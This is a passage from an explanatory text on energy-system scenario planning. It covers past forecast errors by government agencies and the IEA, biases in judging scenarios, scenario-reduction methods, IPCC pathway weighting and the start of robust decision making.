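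Two official scenario sets, published by the Department of Trade and Industry in 1995 and 2000, missed the fall in demand caused by the 2008 recession. The 1995 set had six scenarios, which combined economic growth of 1.75%, 2.25% or 2.75% a year with an oil price of $10 or $20 a barrel. The department expected them to "encompass the likely range of possible outturns". In 2000 it used the same two drivers with updated figures, and didn't consider a recession of that kind.

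The University of Birmingham produced the widest single set of scenarios in 1982, taking high-demand assumptions from the government and low-demand ones from an environmental research institute that disagreed with the government. The campaign group Friends of the Earth had published scenarios of sharply falling demand that people at the time thought extreme. They proved more accurate than the government's 1979 projections.

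The scenarios of the 1970s and 1980s covered the actual total, but they assumed faster economic growth than Britain achieved and high fossil-fuel prices that did not last. All of them overestimated coal's role, and nearly all underestimated that of gas, because experts thought gas too valuable to burn in power stations. The exception was a Birmingham scenario without nuclear power, in which gas had to fill the gap. Britain kept nuclear power but still built gas-fired power stations, so this unlikely scenario had exposed a weak assumption that the likelier ones shared.

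### American forecasts for the year 2000

In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) reviewed dozens of forecasts of American energy use in 2000, most of them from the 1970s. Actual use was about 103 exajoules, at the very bottom of the forecast range. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was 201 exajoules, and a 1975 revision was still 172.

In 1979, the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson forecast energy consumption in 2000 using oil and electricity prices close to the actual ones, but their figure of 168 exajoules was over 60% too high. Later researchers found that models of this kind could reproduce actual consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The models could not represent technology improving in response to the oil shocks, so running more price scenarios would not have helped much.

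The physicist Amory Lovins, who argued for efficiency and renewable energy, projected total energy use almost exactly. But his scenario had energy use falling by the end of the century, when it was rising, and it relied far more on renewables than the country did. A 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future got 1980 right by luck, because it underestimated growth before the embargo and overestimated it afterwards, and the errors offset each other. Its middle projection for 2000 was 141 exajoules.

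California's planners watched demand more closely than any other variable. Since 1988, the state's energy commission had usually forecast peak demand to within 5%, and it tended to guess too high. The state still suffered repeated power cuts in 2000 and 2001, because of problems with supply rather than unexpected demand. A dry winter had reduced hydroelectric imports, neighbouring states needed more of their own power, many power stations were out of service at once, and the rules of a newly deregulated market allowed suppliers to manipulate prices.

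*AEO Retrospective 2025* (EIA, 2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, compares the agency's past projections with outcomes. It doesn't settle whether outcomes fell within the full range of cases, because the exercise concentrates on the main projection, as EIA explained in an earlier edition. *Estimation of the year-on-year volatility and the unpredictability of the United States* (Sherwin, Henrion and Azevedo, 2018) counted extreme errors in EIA's projections and found that they had become more frequent.

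### Six editions of the World Energy Outlook

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body founded after the 1973 oil crisis, publishes the most widely used global scenarios in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Fazendeiro and Simões (2021), in *Historical Variation of IEA Energy and CO2 Emission Projections*, took the baseline projections for 2010 from six editions published between 1994 and 2004. The table gives growth from 1994 to 2010, in per cent, with the average projection in brackets:

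| | Energy use | Carbon dioxide | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 43 (35) | 47 (44) | 68 (73) |
| OECD (mostly rich countries) | 14 (17) | 9 (19) | 32 (41) |
| China | 161 (62) | 200 (84) | 354 (172) |
| India | 99 (91) | 142 (145) | 145 (209) |
| Africa | 64 (35) | 80 (96) | 87 (114) |

The world figures look accurate partly because errors cancelled out. China's emissions grew more than twice as much as projected, while rich countries' emissions grew half as much as projected.

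Electricity demand, which matters most to anyone planning a power station, fell outside the range of the six projections in all eight regions studied. It was below the lowest projection in seven of them, including the world as a whole, and above the highest in China. This is a harsh test, since the projections were successive baselines for much the same future and were not designed to be diverse. But a planner who used the spread between editions to measure uncertainty would have underestimated it in every region.

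### Solar power

The IEA's 2012 outlook contained four scenarios. In New Policies, governments cautiously carried out their recent promises, and the world's solar capacity grew from 67 gigawatts in 2011 to just over 600 in 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035*. Actual capacity reached about 2,800 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. It grew about 31% a year, compared with just under 10% in the scenario. The 450 Scenario, the most ambitious of the four on climate, had more solar capacity in 2035 than New Policies, but still far less than the world had in 2025.

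Later editions repeated the error from a higher starting point:

| Edition and scenario | Solar power in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, New Policies | Just over 600 GW in total by 2035 | About 2,800 GW by the end of 2025 |
| 2022, Net Zero Emissions by 2050 | Additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040 | Over 600 GW added in 2025 |
| 2025, Current Policies | Additions of about 540 GW a year to 2035 | Over 600 GW added in 2025 |

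The 2022 figure comes from a study of three decades of outlooks, which Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer summarised in pv magazine. They found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate and those of solar power far too low. They advocate fully renewable energy systems and project several times more solar power than the IEA does, but the record of installations doesn't depend on their views. The 2025 figure is from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

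Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, attributes the error in the New Policies scenario to the IEA's assumption that annual installations would stay roughly constant. Each year the IEA raised the starting point to match the latest installations but kept this assumption. Projected total capacity therefore grew in a roughly straight line, while the industry was expanding its factories and installing more every year.

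The IEA can fairly say that New Policies was never a forecast. It showed what would follow from the policies governments had announced, and governments later adopted stronger ones. But this defends only one scenario, and doesn't help a planner who needed the whole set to include cheap and abundant solar power.

Costs followed the same pattern. In 2015 the Energy Watch Group, a campaigning organisation, complained that solar already cost as little as the IEA assumed it would between 2025 and 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015).

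Larger scenario sets have not solved this problem. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares about 570 scenario projections, produced by 13 models for the United Nations' climate panel, with a statistical forecast of costs. For solar power, 85% of the projections were above the forecast's median and none was below its 15th percentile. In 570 independent draws from that forecast, about 85 should fall below the 15th percentile, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 10⁴⁰. With 13 independent draws, one for each model, the chance is 12%. The projections are therefore more like 13 independent opinions than 570. Wind projections were much better centred, with 38% above the median. The benchmark is also a forecast, so the solar projections could still turn out right, but many of them overstated even today's cost of solar power.

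### The European gas crisis of 2022

In October 2021, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, gas was already expensive. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2021* attributed the price rises to the rebound from the pandemic, the weather and supply interruptions. Across its four scenarios, gas prices in the European Union in 2030 ranged from $3.90 to $7.70 per million British thermal units.

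In 2022, as Russia cut its pipeline deliveries, the European price averaged about $40, five times the top of that range. It fell to about $13 in 2023 and $11 in 2024, still above every scenario's figure for 2030.

The comparison is a little unfair because long-term scenarios describe trends and 2022 was a spike, but omitting spikes is also a weakness of these scenarios. Of the twelve British exercises, only one, from 1994, included sudden jumps in fuel prices. The rest used smooth curves, which leave out a cost that planners could estimate. Suppose a gas-fired power station has a 25-year life and the discount rate is 5%. If gas costs five times the normal price for one year, five years after opening, this adds as much to the discounted fuel bill as a price 22% higher in every year. A planner could test that with an ordinary sensitivity analysis, although it would not show whether the owner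 could survive the bad year.

Planners could have imagined the event, since Russia had interrupted gas supplies through Ukraine in 2006 and 2009. In 2014 the European Commission had 38 countries test what would happen if Russian gas stopped for one month or for six. Emergency officials had therefore examined the scenario, but those planning for 2040 mostly left it out. Dessler, a climate scientist, points out that few energy forecasts anticipated the wars in Ukraine and Iran, although both affect which energy sources countries will use.

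### Data centres in American plans

American electricity demand barely grew between the late 2000s and 2020, and planners came to expect that to continue. In January 2022, the grid operator PJM forecast that peak summer demand would rise by 0.4% a year over the following decade. In January 2026, it forecast growth of 3.6% a year, from about 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 222 in 2036, mostly because of data centres. Over ten years, the newer rate would increase demand by 42%, compared with 4% at the older rate.

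Forecasts of the data centres' own consumption proved too low. In 2016, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that American data centres would use 73 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020, barely more than in 2014. Its other scenarios, apart from a comparison case without recent efficiency gains, examined how much further efficiency could reduce that figure, so the main projection was the highest practical one. In 2024 the laboratory estimated that data centres had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, and gave a range of 325 to 580 for 2028.

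The earlier plans underestimated current demand, but nobody knows whether the new ones are right about 2036. Developers often apply to several utilities for the same data centre, so forecasts may count it more than once, and efficiency could improve again as it did in the 2010s. American utilities in the early 1970s also projected a few years of rapid growth far into the future. A planner who replaced a flat forecast with a steep one would still be relying on a single forecast.

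### Why the ranges were too narrow

More scenarios reduce the misses that come from drawing only a few from the right range. Most of the misses above had other causes.

Sometimes every scenario shares an assumption. All twelve British exercises assumed steady economic growth. Most of those published after 1997 assumed that Britain would cut its emissions, and UKERC (2014), a British energy research centre, found that climate goals were also met in most of its own later scenarios. AEMO's three scenarios share a similar assumption. Adding more scenarios doesn't help if they all share the assumption, but a single scenario without it would expose the gap. British emissions did fall, but largely because heavy industry shrank, the economy slumped and gas replaced coal.

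Anchoring on the present explains the solar projections and, probably, the flat American demand forecasts. *The gravity of status quo* (2020) argues that the IEA's outlooks have a general status quo bias in favour of fossil fuels. Adding scenarios between the existing limits doesn't correct this bias, so the limits themselves have to move. Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and colleagues use a model's past errors to put probability ranges around its new projections in *Probabilistic uncertainty forecasting in electricity system models in 31 European countries* (2023). For example, if demand ten years ahead has turned out anywhere from 30% below to 20% above the projection, the planner applies that range to the next projection. This is a sensible minimum, but it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. A correction based on decades of overestimated American demand would have lowered the range just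 before data centres increased demand.

Shocks are easier to add, provided that whoever commissions the scenarios allows them. *Seven Tomorrows*, an American study that Craig and colleagues describe, includes a deliberately implausible scenario because something that could not plausibly be foreseen might upset all the careful ones. In it, a preacher from the West persuades the nation to consume less. Planners can use such a story to learn which investments would suffer if demand collapsed, even if they don't believe it.

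Running a model more times doesn't help when the important variable isn't in it. Britain privatised its electricity industry and opened it to competition in the 1980s and 1990s. This changed what companies built more than most of the uncertainties in the scenarios did, but none of the scenario exercises from that time included it. Trutnevyte and colleagues suggest this may have been because no number in a cost model represents a change of ownership. The government's 2002 *Energy Review* built scenarios around how society might be governed, but the change had already happened.

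Nobody can close every gap. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, calculate how quickly surprises accumulate. If a system has 15 independent, normally distributed uncertainties, the odds are about even that at least one ends up more than two standard deviations from its expected value. With 250 the odds are even for three standard deviations, which any one of them exceeds only 0.27% of the time. For the 18 parameters in AEMO's scenarios, the same formula gives a 57% chance of at least one surprise beyond two standard deviations:

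1 − 0.9545¹⁸ = 0.57

The true figure is probably lower because many of the parameters are correlated. A surprise also matters only if it changes the ranking of plans. But three scenarios are unlikely to cover every parameter.

Trutnevyte and colleagues recommend drawing on several organisations with different methods, because the British scenario sets covered the most when pooled. The organisations have to stay independent, however. When the government revised its 1978 forecast a year later to take account of its critics, the new range was much narrower than the spread of views it drew on. A more recent British review found that research cultures and the way organisations commissioned scenarios had limited the scenarios before any modelling began. According to the Tyndall Centre's *UK energy experts call for wider range of plausible futures*, the scenarios of the past two decades were persistently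 optimistic about some technologies, underestimated others and played down changes in demand. Slides from a talk on the review at the University of Oxford (2026) describe those scenarios as "not wrong about the future", only narrow, which understates the errors the review lists.

### Using a set with a scenario missing

An incomplete set can still lead to a good decision if the chosen plan also copes with the scenario that nobody wrote. Planners can get some idea of this by hiding one column of the outcome matrix, choosing a plan from the others and then looking at its cost in the hidden column. In the invented example, with the staged line included and equal probabilities for the two remaining scenarios, the results in billions of dollars are:

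| Hidden scenario | Lowest average cost in the other two | Cost in the hidden scenario | Lowest possible there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand | Staged (17) | 11 | 10 |
| Central demand | Staged (15) | 15 | 14 |
| High demand | Small, Medium and Staged tie (13) | 30, 21 or 19 | 18 |

If the scenario set omits low or central demand, the company still builds the staged line and loses only 1. If it omits high demand, the Small, Medium and Staged plans tie on average cost, although one of them will cost 11 more than another if demand turns out to be high. Minimax regret would break the tie in favour of Staged, whose largest regret under low and central demand is 1, compared with 2 for Small and Medium.

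AEMO could run this test on its 102 cells, leaving out one scenario at a time, without new modelling. If the choice stayed the same whichever scenario was left out, that would be modest evidence that it might hold up under events outside the set. The evidence would be only modest because the omitted scenario belongs to the same family as the others. Building the line in stages lets the company adjust to how much power the cities need, but it doesn't help the company if nobody builds the wind farms at the other end.

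### What scenarios do to judgement

Even a scenario that never happens may improve decisions by changing how people think. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, using three field experiments in which transport specialists judged long-range infrastructure investments before and after working with scenarios. The experiments found no general fall in confidence, although advocates of scenario planning often say that it makes experts less overconfident. The specialists viewed an investment more favorably after a scenario in which it was useful and less favorably after one in which it was not. After using several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments.

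The preference for flexibility is encouraging, since planners need flexible plans when their list of scenarios is incomplete. The other result is worrying, because if experts judge an investment by how it does in the scenarios they see, they will undervalue one that pays off mainly in a future nobody described. The specialists were also giving opinions rather than spending money, and nobody yet knows whether the investments they came to favour were better.

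People find it hard to allow for what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to estimate how often various problems would stop a car from starting. Those who saw the full list put 7.8% of the cases under "all other problems". Another group saw a list without three of the main causes, including the ignition system. To match the first group's estimates, they should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. Planners who reserve a little probability for "something else" will probably reserve too little.

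Vivid detail, by contrast, makes the futures on the list seem more likely than they are. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned professional forecasters at a 1982 conference (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the probability that American oil consumption would fall by 30% in 1983, and another estimated the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The average estimates were 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the combination, although the combination can't be more likely than the fall alone. The price rise made the combination easier to believe by supplying a reason for the fall, and good scenario writers supply such reasons throughout.

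Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions. In one exercise, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked experts for the probabilities of different futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. He then had them work through detailed scenarios of how each future could come about. Afterwards they rated more of the futures as likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more susceptible than those who held to one big idea, because they could imagine more ways for each scenario to come true.

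Inflated probabilities do little harm if the planner compares them with one another, but they mislead anyone who looks at only one. Suppose that after such an exercise an adviser puts low demand at 40%, central demand at 60% and high demand at 80%. A company choosing among the three original lines might see the 80% and build Large. But the figures add up to 180%. Scaled down to total 100%, they put high demand at 44%, and it would have to be above 57% for Large to beat Medium.

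## Reducing thousands of scenarios to a few

Varying many conditions at once, or pooling the work of many organisations, leaves fewer gaps than writing three scenarios by hand. It also produces more scenarios than most planning models can handle, since stochastic optimisation needs a separate copy of the later decisions for each scenario. Scenario reduction replaces the large set with a few weighted scenarios, chosen to produce nearly the same plan as the full set would.

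### Where large sets come from

Some planners draw scenarios at random, as the Swiss biomass study did when it sampled 1,000 combinations of demand, costs and fuel supplies. Others build a scenario tree that branches in every period. A tree with three branches per period has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths after ten periods, and each additional period triples the number. The largest databases pool scenarios from research groups around the world.

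Combining data from different weather years multiplies the number of scenarios. Maloney, Cornachione and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Reduction for Scalable Stochastic Planning of Energy Storage Resources*, planned storage for the western American grid using 40 years of weather and three possible paths for storage costs. Each weather year had one set of demand figures and three sets of generation figures. Using every combination would give 40 × 40 × 40 × 40 × 3 = 7,680,000 scenarios, many of them absurd, such as one that pairs demand from a heatwave with hydropower from a cool, wet year. Keeping each year's figures together left 40 × 3 = 120 scenarios.

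### The distance between two sets

To turn the full set into the reduced one, the planner has to move probability from the scenarios that go to the ones that stay. The probability distance between the sets is the least total movement that will do this, counting both how much probability moves and how far:

D = min over π of Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ c(i, j)

Here πᵢⱼ is the probability moved from scenario i in the full set to scenario j in the reduced set, and c(i, j) measures how different the two scenarios are. The amounts leaving scenario i must add up to its original probability, and the total arriving at scenario j is its new probability.

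The formula becomes much simpler if every scenario in the reduced set comes from the original set. Each dropped scenario then sends all its probability to its nearest survivor, so

D = Σ pᵢ × (distance from i to the nearest kept scenario), summed over the dropped scenarios

Werner, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs*, credit this result to the mathematicians Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch, who proved it in 2003. The planner still has to decide which scenarios to keep, and there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose ten out of 59,049. The same mathematicians proposed a shortcut called forward selection:

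1. Start with nothing in the reduced set.
2. For each remaining scenario, calculate what D would be if it joined the set, and add the one that gives the smallest D.
3. Repeat step 2 until the set is as large as the planner wants.
4. Give each dropped scenario's probability to its nearest survivor.

Suppose a planner has five scenarios for peak demand in a city and wants to keep two. The distance between scenarios is the difference in gigawatts.

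| Peak demand (GW) | Probability | D if kept alone | D if kept with 16 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6.9 | 3.3 | – |
| 12 | 30% | 5.3 | 2.9 | – |
| 16 | 30% | **4.5** | – | 70% |
| 24 | 20% | 7.7 | **2.1** | 30% |
| 27 | 10% | 10.1 | 2.4 | – |

The first round selects 16, because 0.1 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 11 = 4.5 is the lowest in its column. The second round adds 24. The probabilities of the scenarios at 10 and 12 are then added to that of 16, and the probability of the one at 27 is added to that of 24.

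Keeping 12 and 24 would have been better, with a distance of only 1.7, but forward selection never undoes an earlier choice. The reduced set also has a higher average demand than the original (18.4 gigawatts against 16.9) and a lower maximum. Losing the maximum is common because dropping an unlikely extreme adds little to D. A planner mainly worried about power cuts might want to keep it anyway.

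### From 59,049 paths to ten

Liu and Teytaud cite a doctoral thesis from Iowa State University for its examples with more than a thousand scenarios. In it, Feng (2014), in *Scenario Generation and Reduction for Long-term and Short-term Power System Generation Planning*, worked out which power stations a hypothetical American system should build over twenty years. Feng fitted a statistical model to electricity demand and natural gas prices from 1973 to 2010, then divided the twenty years into ten periods with three branches each:

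| Change over two years | Demand | Gas price | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | +1% | −10% | 52% |
| Branch 2 | +8% | +31% | 30% |
| Branch 3 | +8% | +114% | 18% |

The most extreme of the 59,049 paths takes the third branch every time, and on that path gas ends up about 2,000 times as expensive as it started. The path has about a three in 100 million chance of occurring, so a planner can safely drop it.

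Feng reduced the set to between 10 and 100 paths in two ways. One was a faster version of forward selection. The other began by finding the cheapest plan for each path separately. It grouped paths whose plans had similar numbers of each type of generator in the last ten years, then used forward selection to pick one path from each group. To compare the two, Feng took the plan that each reduced set produced and calculated its average cost over all 59,049 paths:

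| Paths kept | Cost, forward selection ($ billion) | Cost, grouped first ($ billion) | Computing time, forward selection (hours) | Computing time, grouped first (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 217.9 | 374.3 | 31 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 217.8 | 220.5 | 63 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 217.9 | 219.7 | 158 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 217.6 | 219.6 | 398 | 3.3 |

With 20 or more paths, grouping first saved a lot of computing time and produced plans that cost about 1% more. With ten paths, the plan cost far more, at $374 billion, but $156 billion of that was a penalty for unmet demand, which Feng set at $10 million per megawatt-hour. National Grid used £17,000 per megawatt-hour in 2015. At that value, the penalty would be less than $1 billion, and the plan would cost about as much as the others.

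The table doesn't show how much either method lost by dropping paths, because Feng never solved the problem with all 59,049. Forward selection's costs barely changed between 10 and 100 paths, which suggests that ten were enough for this problem. But the problem left little room for the two methods' plans to differ. In Feng's year-by-year plans, both methods end with the same number of every type of generator, and coal, nuclear, wind and coal-gasification plants all reach the maximum the model allowed. The plans differ only in when the company builds the generators.

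### Close inputs, different plans

Forward selection usually measures how far apart scenarios are in their inputs, such as demand and fuel prices, so it would keep the same scenarios whether the planner was choosing power stations, transmission lines or batteries. Feng adds that an input can dominate the distance just because its units produce large numbers.

More seriously, two scenarios with similar inputs may call for different plans. Suppose the city in the example can already import 25 gigawatts, so it needs a new line only in the scenario with 27 gigawatts of demand. Forward selection moved that scenario's probability to the one at 24, so a planner who used the reduced set would never build the line. The scenarios at 10 and 16 are twice as far apart as those at 24 and 27, yet the same plan suits both.

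*Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering in Stochastic Optimization* (Keutchayan, Ortmann and Rei, 2021) gives an example in which the cost depends on the size of two inputs but hardly at all on whether they are positive or negative. Scenarios that should be grouped together therefore lie on opposite sides of a graph of the inputs. Standard methods grouped neighbouring scenarios instead, which led to the wrong decision.

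### Grouping scenarios by what they would have the planner do

The alternative is to compare scenarios by their plans. Hewitt, Ortmann and Rei (2018), in *Decision-Based Scenario Clustering for Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, find the best plan for each scenario and calculate its regret in each of the others, which is how much worse it does there than that scenario's own best plan. Two scenarios are close if each one's plan does well in the other. The same cross-evaluation fills in the outcome matrix.

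In the invented example of the three transmission lines, the low and central demand scenarios are close, because the plan for either one costs an extra 2 if the other occurs. The low and high demand scenarios are far apart, because building Small costs an extra 12 if demand is high, and building Large costs an extra 7 if demand is low.

Bertsimas and Mundru, in *Optimization-Based Scenario Reduction for Data-Driven Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization*, average the losses in the two directions. Werner and colleagues count only one of them. If the planner drops high demand and keeps low demand, the company may build Small and face high demand, so the 12 matters and the 7 does not. Their distance is

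c(i, j) = cost in scenario i of the best plan for j − lowest possible cost in scenario i

They proved that forward selection with this distance always picks the best single scenario to plan for. With equal probabilities in the example, D is 4.67 if the planner keeps only low demand, 1.67 for central and 3.33 for high. The planner therefore keeps central demand and builds Medium, which has the lowest average cost of the three lines.

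The guarantee does not cover the staged line. Staged has the lowest average cost, but it is not the best plan for any single scenario, so it plays no part in these distances. If the planner keeps two scenarios, forward selection adds high demand to central, and Medium and Staged tie at 16.33. Keeping low and high demand would have given the same D of 0.67, but Staged would then be clearly cheaper, at 13.67 against 15 for Medium. A reduced set can therefore hide the value of a hedging plan even when the planner measures distance by regret.

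Keutchayan and colleagues use the same matrix differently. They look for a scenario whose best plan costs about as much there as it does on average across its group:

minimise Σₖ pₖ | cost of plan rₖ in scenario rₖ − average cost of plan rₖ over group k |

where rₖ is the scenario that represents group k and pₖ is the group's share of the probability. This allows scenarios with very high and very low costs to share a group if a third lies between them. But it can also go wrong. Reduced to one scenario, the example would keep high demand, because Large costs 18 there and 17.3 on average. The company would build Large, although Medium is cheaper by 1.67 on average.

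### How well it works

Keutchayan and colleagues' method did much better in their own tests than it does in that small example. They first designed delivery networks under uncertain demand, keeping 10 of 75 scenarios in each of 100 randomly generated problems. The table gives the share of problems in which the resulting design cost at most 10% or 2% more than the best one:

| Method | Within 10% | Within 2% |
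|---|---|---|
| Grouping by cost | 86% | 51% |
| Grouping by inputs (k-means) | 36% | 16% |
| Random choice | 1% | 1% |

The scenarios that produced the best designs represented demand poorly. Their average demand was too high in every problem, while the k-means scenarios matched the true average exactly. A planner who uses such a set to choose investments should not also publish it as a summary of what might happen.

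A second test used ten problems, each with 100 scenarios, about where to put facilities such as depots. The full problems were so large that after up to six hours of computing, the answers were guaranteed only to be within about 8% to 17% of the optimum. Planning for one well-chosen scenario took less than 40 minutes and came within 3%. The choice of scenario mattered a lot, because only two or three in every hundred would have come within 5%.

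Werner and colleagues tested their distance on a power system, but for the short-term problem of choosing which power stations to start up for the next day when wind output is uncertain. They compared it with other distances using the same selection procedure. On a network with 300 connection points, planning for one scenario out of 1,000 cost an average of 2.4% more than planning for all of them, and planning for five cost 0.4% more. Other distances often needed 25 scenarios or more to do as well. However, the solver could stop once it was within 1% of the optimum, so the 0.4% is smaller than the possible error in the benchmark. On a smaller network, which they solved far more precisely, five scenarios out of 200 left a loss of about 2%.

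Both studies support comparing scenarios by the plans they lead to, but neither involves long-lived energy investments. Tomorrow's wind has a well-measured range, and the thousand scenarios all came from one forecast, whereas scenarios for 2050 can differ in far more ways. In *Scenario reduction for stochastic unit commitment with wind penetration*, Feng and Ryan (2014) also found a smaller advantage in day-ahead planning. Schedules from their problem-specific method were more reliable than those from forward selection but cost about as much to operate.

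The main disadvantage is computing time. With N scenarios, the planner must solve N planning problems and then evaluate each plan in the other N − 1 scenarios. Feng's paths would require about 3.5 billion evaluations. *A scenario-cluster-based and enhanced progressive hedging algorithm for the two-stage stochastic quadratic problem* is one of several recent studies that simplify the calculation by letting yes-or-no decisions take fractional values.

 

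But that 2026 algorithm still has to compare every pair of scenarios. Werner and colleagues avoid most of these comparisons by first using a distance that is faster to compute to cut 1,000 scenarios to 50, then applying their own distance only to those 50. This took about two and a half minutes instead of 45, with almost no loss of quality.

For long-term planning, many modellers still group scenarios by their inputs. Maloney and colleagues condensed each of their 40 weather years into ten numbers, sorted the years into three groups and kept the most typical year from each. Combining these three years with the three storage-cost paths gave nine scenarios. Planning for all nine instead of one saved about $9 billion over thirty years, or 0.7% of the total cost.

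They then tried four and five groups of weather years. Total cost changed by only −1.5% and +3.0%, so they concluded that the number of groups made little difference. But those changes amount to $19 billion and $39 billion, both more than the $9 billion the method saved. Total cost is also the wrong thing to check, because a harsher set of weather years can raise the cost of every plan without changing which one is best. A better test, following Feng's example, would compare the costs of the plans from three, four and five groups over all 120 scenarios.

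### The IPCC's illustrative pathways

People can also choose a few scenarios by judgement. For its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collected scenarios from research groups around the world. *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways* (Kikstra, 2022) counts 2,266 submissions during a 22-month open call. According to the IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Chapter 03*, 1,202 of them contained enough information to assess how much warming they would cause.

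The panel checked the scenarios against historical statistics and sorted them by warming. It then chose five "illustrative mitigation pathways", each with a different main feature:

- heavy reliance on renewables;
- low demand for energy;
- extensive removal of carbon dioxide from the air;
- a gradual strengthening of current policies;
- a broader shift towards sustainable development.

The IPCC added two pathways with higher emissions for comparison. It says it based the selection on storylines that emerged from its assessment. The *AR6 Scenario Explorer and Scenarios Database*, hosted by the Austrian research institute IIASA, explains that the panel also wanted a variety of models. The seven pathways come from six models.

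Forward selection would probably have dropped the unusual scenarios, because if all 1,202 counted equally, removing one would move less than a tenth of a percent of the probability. The panel kept them because they showed distinct ways to cut emissions. But its pathways have no weights, so a planner can't use them to calculate an expected cost without adding some. The pathways also mix plans with scenarios, since heavy reliance on renewables is a choice for governments but an outside condition for a company deciding whether to build one transmission line.

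### Why the database is not a random sample

The share of scenarios with some feature depends on what researchers happened to produce and submit, so it should not be treated as the probability of that feature. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem and calls the database an "ensemble of opportunity" for this reason. A team that runs its model fifty times has fifty times the influence of one that runs its model once. Large comparison projects also ask many teams to run the same few designs, which fills the database with near-copies.

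The IPCC has dealt with such problems case by case. For a report in 2018, it left 13 scenarios from one group out of its emissions statistics because they were almost identical, but kept them for other purposes. Beath and colleagues propose a general formula for the weight of scenario i:

wᵢ = Rᵢ × Qᵢ / Dᵢ

R and Q both run from 0 to 1. R measures how relevant a scenario is to the question, and Q measures its quality, such as whether its figures for recent years match what happened. D is at least 1 and rises with the number of similar scenarios in the database, so each near-copy has less influence. Similarity depends on emissions, economic growth, energy use and methods of cutting emissions.

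When they applied the diversity part of the formula to the 97 scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the median year for reaching net zero across all greenhouse gases moved from 2098 to 2088. However, only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero this century. If the others count as later, the unweighted median is the second-latest date among the 50, so a small change in the weights can shift it by years. Among the 50 alone, the median moved only from 2071 to 2068. The median year for net-zero carbon dioxide hardly changed.

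The weights also depend on which variables the analyst compares and how close two scenarios must be to count as similar. The formula reduces the weight of similar scenarios whether one team copied another or both worked independently, even though independent agreement is a reason to take a result more seriously.

Similarity in world emissions may not matter much to a grid planner, because two scenarios with the same emissions could put wind farms at opposite ends of the country and require different transmission lines. A planner who uses such a database could first reduce the influence of the modelling teams that submitted the most scenarios, then group the scenarios by the lines they require. Without the first step, each group's weight would depend on how many scenarios were submitted.

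## Testing plans against thousands of scenarios

Scenario reduction discards most of a large set before anyone has chosen a plan, and the discarded scenarios may include the one in which the plan would fail. Robust decision making keeps the whole set and starts with a plan. The planner runs the plan through hundreds or thousands of sampled futures and looks for the conditions in which it does badly. The planner then writes a few scenarios, each describing a way for that plan to fail.

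Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, written at RAND, where Herman Kahn had worked. They argued that any small set of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong, so planners should look for plans that do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a very wide range of futures. They applied the method to global sustainable development and found no fixed strategy that did so across the whole range. They ended with an adaptive strategy called Safety Valve, which sets an environmental milestone but relaxes it if the cost gets too high. They then searched for the futures in which Safety Valve did worst.

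Planners first list four things: the conditions they can't control, the actions they can take, the measures they will judge results by, and the relationships that connect these, which usually take the form of a computer model.

### Sampling and the failure threshold

Suppose the grid company in the invented example leans towards the medium line. It sets a range for each of five uncertain conditions: demand growth (0% to 4% a year), gas prices ($4 to $12 per million British thermal units), construction costs, battery prices and the time needed to get permits. Testing every combination of ten values for each condition would take 100,000 runs. Analysts usually avoid this with Latin hypercube sampling. For 1,000 runs, they divide each range into 1,000 equal slices, take one value from every slice and randomly combine the values of the five conditions into 1,000 sets, each called a "future".

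The computer calculates what every line would cost in every future, and the company decides what counts as failure. Here, Medium fails if its regret is above $2 billion, which happens in 200 of the 1,000 futures. OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a guide to software for testing energy models, suggests flagging either runs that cost over 20% more than a baseline or the most expensive quarter of runs. Flagging the most expensive quarter is a poor test of a plan, because a quarter of the runs will fail however good the plan is.

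The sample covers each range evenly so that no part of it goes untested. Growth near 4% therefore gets as many runs as growth near 1%, even if nobody considers them equally likely, so the 200 failures don't mean Medium has a 20% chance of failing.

### Finding the conditions for failure

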